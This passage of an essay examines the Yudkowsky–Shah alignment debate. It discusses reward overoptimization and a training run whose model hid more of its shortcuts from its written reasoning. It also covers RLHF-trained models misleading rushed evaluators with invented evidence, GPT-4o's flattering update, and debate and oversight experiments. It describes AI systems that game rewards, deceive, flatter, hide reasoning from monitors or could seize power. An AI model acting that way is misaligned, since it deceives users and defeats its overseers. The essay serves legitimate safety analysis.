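Developers can also train a system directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same kind of curve fits this method, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for V. Correcting for the length of replies did not reduce the problem and might have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the rise and fall and examines how far developers should optimize given the number of comparisons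 they have. They need a rule for this because outside the laboratory they have no gold score to use in deciding when to stop.

In all of these experiments, optimizing past the peak would only give users worse replies than they could have had. That is much less harmful than the disasters in Yudkowsky's examples.

Evidence about patches is more scattered. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame, and it exploited a rule that let damaged warships trade places with ships in the rear. The organizers changed the rules, but by Lenat's account the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One of the new loopholes rewarded a damaged ship for sinking itself, because staying afloat would have made the fleet less agile.

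The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked whether a learner could do better by working out what its patches have in common. If a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, its owner can forbid it to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones. A better robot would infer that it shouldn't break vases of any color. Armstrong wondered whether enough patches could teach an AI restrictions that nobody had written down, such as not imprisoning small children, without teaching it to manipulate the people who write the patches. Pretraining makes the inference about vases look fairly easy, but a learner can also infer what its overseers can see.

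Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, words related to taking shortcuts to a high score became 61% rarer, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the same run. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion, the shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 is about 4.1), while those it mentioned fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly level, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the fall.

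This small run did not feed into any production model, and it led to a loss of honesty, not a catastrophe. The model also need not have been scheming, since training may simply have reinforced whatever behavior escaped the pressure. But the result is awkward for Shah, who hopes to catch problems in testing, because anyone relying on the written reasoning would have seen fewer warnings just as the model was taking more shortcuts.

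## Yudkowsky's two answers: goals that come apart and feedback that is wrong

By the last session, Shah was complaining that whenever he asked why a powerful AI would have a bad goal, he heard how capable the AI would be and how it would remove any humans who stood in the way of that goal. He told Yudkowsky that this was circular, because it took the bad goal for granted.

An exchange about science had especially confused Shah. Yudkowsky had argued that a model able to predict scientific writing must contain something that does science, and that doing science involves setting a goal of predicting some part of reality and working towards it. Shah asked why human scientists don't then take over the world to do the best possible science. Yudkowsky answered, half joking, that most of them aren't smart enough. But Shah's point was that scientists pursue predictions for the sake of other goals,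 and those other goals determine whether anyone gets hurt.

Yudkowsky ran out of energy before he addressed this. In his written answer of February 2022, he gave two kinds of reasons for expecting bad goals.

### Goals that only coincide with the ratings

His first answer was that training keeps whatever machinery scores well, which may not have the goal the ratings were meant to teach. A system pursuing a different goal will also score well as long as that goal leads to highly rated behaviour. If raters always check the statutes, a system whose goal is honest advice and one whose goal is its readers' approval will both tell the tenant to look up the deadline. The two goals may lead to different behaviour when the system becomes more capable and meets new situations. Yudkowsky expected the system's planning ability to carry over to those situations much further than the match between its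 goal and the ratings would.

There is some reason to expect this asymmetry. If a planner has a false belief about chemistry, its plans will fail, which gives it a reason to correct the belief. Having a different goal from its developers doesn't make its plans fail, so it gets no similar reason to change the goal. This explains why a bad goal could persist in a very capable system, but it doesn't show that the goal was bad to begin with.

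Yudkowsky couldn't say what the bad goal would be, and he thought nobody could have predicted human desires from how natural selection works. He suggested that a system might acquire "66,666 different shards of desire", each tied to a different kind of prediction problem. In a larger mind these might merge into one goal that had little to do with predicting well, and the system might then predict well only while it expected people to check. Shah agreed that the lack of a concrete story didn't make anyone safe, but he had already described this problem as something that could go wrong, "as opposed to something that almost certainly goes wrong".

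### What human evolution can show

Yudkowsky's evidence came from human evolution. Natural selection favoured only inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that individuals leave, including through relatives. Yet it produced people who, he pointed out, started building Moon rockets without caring very much about their genetic fitness.

He and Soares developed the comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they explain why natural selection produced substitutes for the goal of passing on genes. A squirrel that hid nuts in order to pass on its genes would have to understand winter, food and mating. Squirrels had to survive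 winters long before they could understand these things, so selection favoured a simple urge to hide nuts. The human taste for sugar arose in a similar way and was a good guide to nutrition until people learned to make sweets. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to develop strange drives of their own, and people to die as a side effect.

The main weakness of the analogy is that natural selection had no developer. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope pointed out that our ancestors never came across ice cream, so selection could not act against wanting it. Developers can invent the equivalent of ice cream, see whether a model pursues it, and train the model not to. They can also look for cases where honest advice and pleasing advice differ, and collect ratings on those. Unlike the squirrel, a language model already has a concept of what its developers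 want when the ratings begin.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* therefore suggests comparing AI training with dog breeding. Breeders control the dogs' surroundings and choose which dogs reproduce, and many breeds rarely attack people unprompted. This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show what a dog would do with vastly more power. The essay acknowledges that a superintelligent dog might replace humans with better owners.

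Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also disputed what the human case implies about abilities. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it dies with them, and selection changes the genome only slightly between generations. Human abilities grew much faster once people could pass on what they had learned. Pope argued that AI training offers no similar gain, because a model already keeps what it learns in training. If he is right, developers may get more warning of a jump in abilities than human evolution suggests.

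Yudkowsky and Soares agree that natural selection differs from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters in training, but they think one of the differences makes training less likely to instill good values. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they point out that everything natural selection built into people had to fit in about 750 megabytes of DNA, so the simplest way to make people look like good friends was to make them actually be good friends. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns in a model, so it could produce one that is honest only where honesty is rewarded.

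This is a good reason to doubt that pressure to seem friendly will by itself make a system really friendly. It is a weaker reason to expect failure when developers deliberately look for convenient dishonesty and train against it. However, they can only train against failures they can stage and recognize. They can tempt a model with a fake chance to seize power but not a real one, and a capable model may be able to tell the difference.

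### Carlsmith's reply to the book

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote an essay, partly as a review of the book, on how human-like the motivations of a safe AI need to be. He accepted that AIs may have strange motives, and that a future optimized very hard for slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless to us. But he thought there was much more room for error if we ask an AI only to follow instructions and turn down chances to go rogue.

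Suppose one AI is committed to honesty and another to what Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain odd cases. The second AI causes a disaster only if it encounters one of those cases and the difference lets it do something terrible. Similarly, image classifiers recognize cats in a somewhat inhuman way but can sort new photographs well enough to be useful. Carlsmith thinks judging whether a photograph shows a cat requires a less exact concept than producing the most cat-like image possible.

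Carlsmith also questioned the book's argument that an AI with many preferences would want power. Yudkowsky and Soares think at least one of the preferences would probably be open-ended, so that more matter and energy could always satisfy it a little better. Carlsmith replied that a slight desire for power doesn't make an AI seize it if the AI also objects to the methods or fears what would happen if it failed. The slight desire would be enough if the AI could take over with almost no effort or risk, but he thinks developers could keep takeover from being that easy for the first systems able to do a lot of safety research.

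The comparison with photographs is less reassuring for an AI that searches for plans. If schmonesty allows one harmful plan in 10,000, a classifier that is occasionally given harmful plans will rarely make a mistake, but a planner that considers 50,000 of them should expect to find about five that its motives allow. Carlsmith recognizes this problem, a form of nearest unblocked strategy, and considers it extremely dangerous to rely on alien motives in an AI smarter than people. But he is right that "not exactly right" does not imply "fatal", and much of the book's case depends on that inference. He is also right that anyone who counts a model's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence should count its good behaviour there too.

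### When the ratings themselves are wrong

Yudkowsky's second answer is that even if training hit its target perfectly, the system would learn the well-known biases in people's ratings, such as treating losses differently from gains of the same size.

Suppose 70% of hurried raters prefer the reply about the deposit that contains the invented statute. If developers fit a scoring model to only 10 comparisons, there is about a 5% chance that most of them favor the honest reply and the model ranks it higher. With 1,000 comparisons, that chance practically disappears, and the reply with the invented statute outscores the honest one by a margin near ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The model would also do very well if developers tested it on new choices by similar raters. More data of this kind makes the model reproduce the raters' mistake more reliably. To correct it, developers would need better ratings,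 perhaps from people with time to look up the statute.

The system can't find the mistake from the ratings alone, because the same ratings could come from raters who want the truth and mistake confidence for it, or from raters who simply like confidence. Yudkowsky said that around 2001 he had proposed that an AI learn people's true values instead of the process behind their feedback, but had never found a reliable way to do this from feedback with systematic errors.

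In Yudkowsky's account, the mistakes become fatal once the system can act on the raters. If the system pursues whatever produces high ratings, tricking a rater works, and taking control of the channel that carries the ratings works even better.

This depends on what the system has learned. It might value the ratings that someone eventually records, in which case drugging the raters would help. It might instead value what the original raters would have said about an outcome if they had heard a fair description of it. Drugging them would then be pointless, since they would have rated that outcome badly. Ratings from weak-safe domains can't show which objective the system has learned, because it never gets the chance to drug anyone there. The second objective would still favour invented statutes, which people could survive. But Goodhart's Curse might also lead a strong search to something far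 worse that the original raters would have approved.

Yudkowsky first argues that the system won't learn the feedback function, and then that learning it would be fatal. These claims are compatible, but together they leave only a narrow possibility for Shah's hope, which is that the system misses the feedback function but still learns something close to V. This could happen if, for example, only 3% of ratings favour invented statutes. A concept of honest advice would account for the other 97%, and the system might treat the 3% as noise. But it would score slightly higher if it also learned when raters make mistakes, so longer training might lead it to do so. Evidence that models learn raters' errors therefore supports Yudkowsky's second answer and counts somewhat against his first.

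### Models that learned to mislead and flatter

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found such evidence in their 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They gave human evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer to a reading-comprehension question or programming problem. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

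Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. A method that detected deception in models deliberately trained to deceive did not work on these models. The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators were rushed, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current systems mislead people. The researchers could measure the errors because both tasks had known answers. Developers can correct the ratings when they have such answers, but they most need human judgment on questions where they don't.

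OpenAI ran into a similar problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

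Yudkowsky and Soares compare the flattery of current models to the squirrel's urge to hide nuts. The GPT-4o update fits Yudkowsky's second answer better, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies and the new reward passed that preference on to the model. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who looked at the behaviour in another way, felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Checking whether users liked the update didn't expose the flattery, because their approval was what had produced it.

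OpenAI could fix the problem quickly because it still had the previous version and the new one could not stop the switch. This is how Shah expected developers to deal with early failures. The episode is much less reassuring about a system that could hide the fault or resist being replaced.

### Using AI to supervise AI

Shah asked Yudkowsky why learning the feedback function would still be fatal if a person and an AI gave the feedback together, and so were smarter than the AI they supervised. He recognized one difficulty. Just as a student can get away with plagiarism under a smarter teacher, an AI may know things about its own thinking that its supervisors don't. Shah thought further research could solve this, and when Yudkowsky asked for something concrete, he described debate:

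1. A person asks a question.
2. Two copies of the same model each give an answer at the same time.
3. The copies argue, and each can point out mistakes in the other's answer.
4. A human judge decides which answer is better.
5. The training procedure rewards the winner and adjusts the model accordingly.

The questions would start with mathematical proofs and matters of fact, move on to ones like whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and end with what to do next in a pivotal act. For the tenant's question, one copy might cite the invented statute and the other might tell the judge to look it up. The judge would have to check only one claim, which even someone in a hurry could do. The scheme works if exposing a false answer is usually easier than defending it.

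Yudkowsky asked about the last stage, when an AI's answer might be to email a DNA sequence to a laboratory and mix the proteins that came back. He wanted to know what would happen if the two copies didn't secretly cooperate and each told the judge that the other's plan was murderous. Shah replied that, if the training had generalized perfectly, there should be a large tree of arguments justifying the right plan in terms people could understand. Yudkowsky didn't believe in the scheme at all, because he doubted that models reasoning in text would ever get that far. That doubt has held up poorly, but his question about the two accusations is still a good one.

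Shah himself worried that a smart enough model might notice it was playing against itself and refuse to compete. He also realized that he couldn't get an answer by asking what would go wrong if generalization worked, because in Yudkowsky's view that question assumed away the whole problem. Yudkowsky emphatically agreed. Debate is mainly a way to get better ratings, so it addresses Yudkowsky's second answer, that the feedback is wrong. It does much less about the first, since a system can win debates honestly throughout training while pursuing a different goal.

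*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper by Shah and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats these as separate problems. It calls faulty feedback "specification gaming" and learned goals that differ from what the feedback rewards "goal misgeneralization". It proposes addressing the first with "amplified oversight", which uses AI help, including debate, to bring human judgments closer to those of someone who understood all the reasons behind the AI's output. For the second, it proposes training on a wider range of difficult cases. It also recommends monitoring and access restrictions to limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway. Shah had evidently come to plan for both of the failures Yudkowsky described, though he could still have thought them far from certain.

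Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue over questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But the debaters could quote the story, and a program verified the quotations, so the judges had some facts they could rely on.

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Joshua Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses games between models to estimate how well weaker systems could supervise stronger ones through a chain of intermediate overseers. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger side would win about 91% of the time in an even contest, the estimated success rate was about 52% for debate but only 10% for finding a backdoor hidden in code. These numbers come from simplified games, but they suggest that how well supervision works depends heavily on the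 task.

The most important task for Shah's plan may be judging whether a proposed way of making AI safe would work. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can't tell which of these proposals are right. Debate might help if the opposing model could point to a specific flaw the judge could check. Researchers could test this with proposals whose flaws they already know, but a judge who understands a known flaw might still miss one nobody has found.
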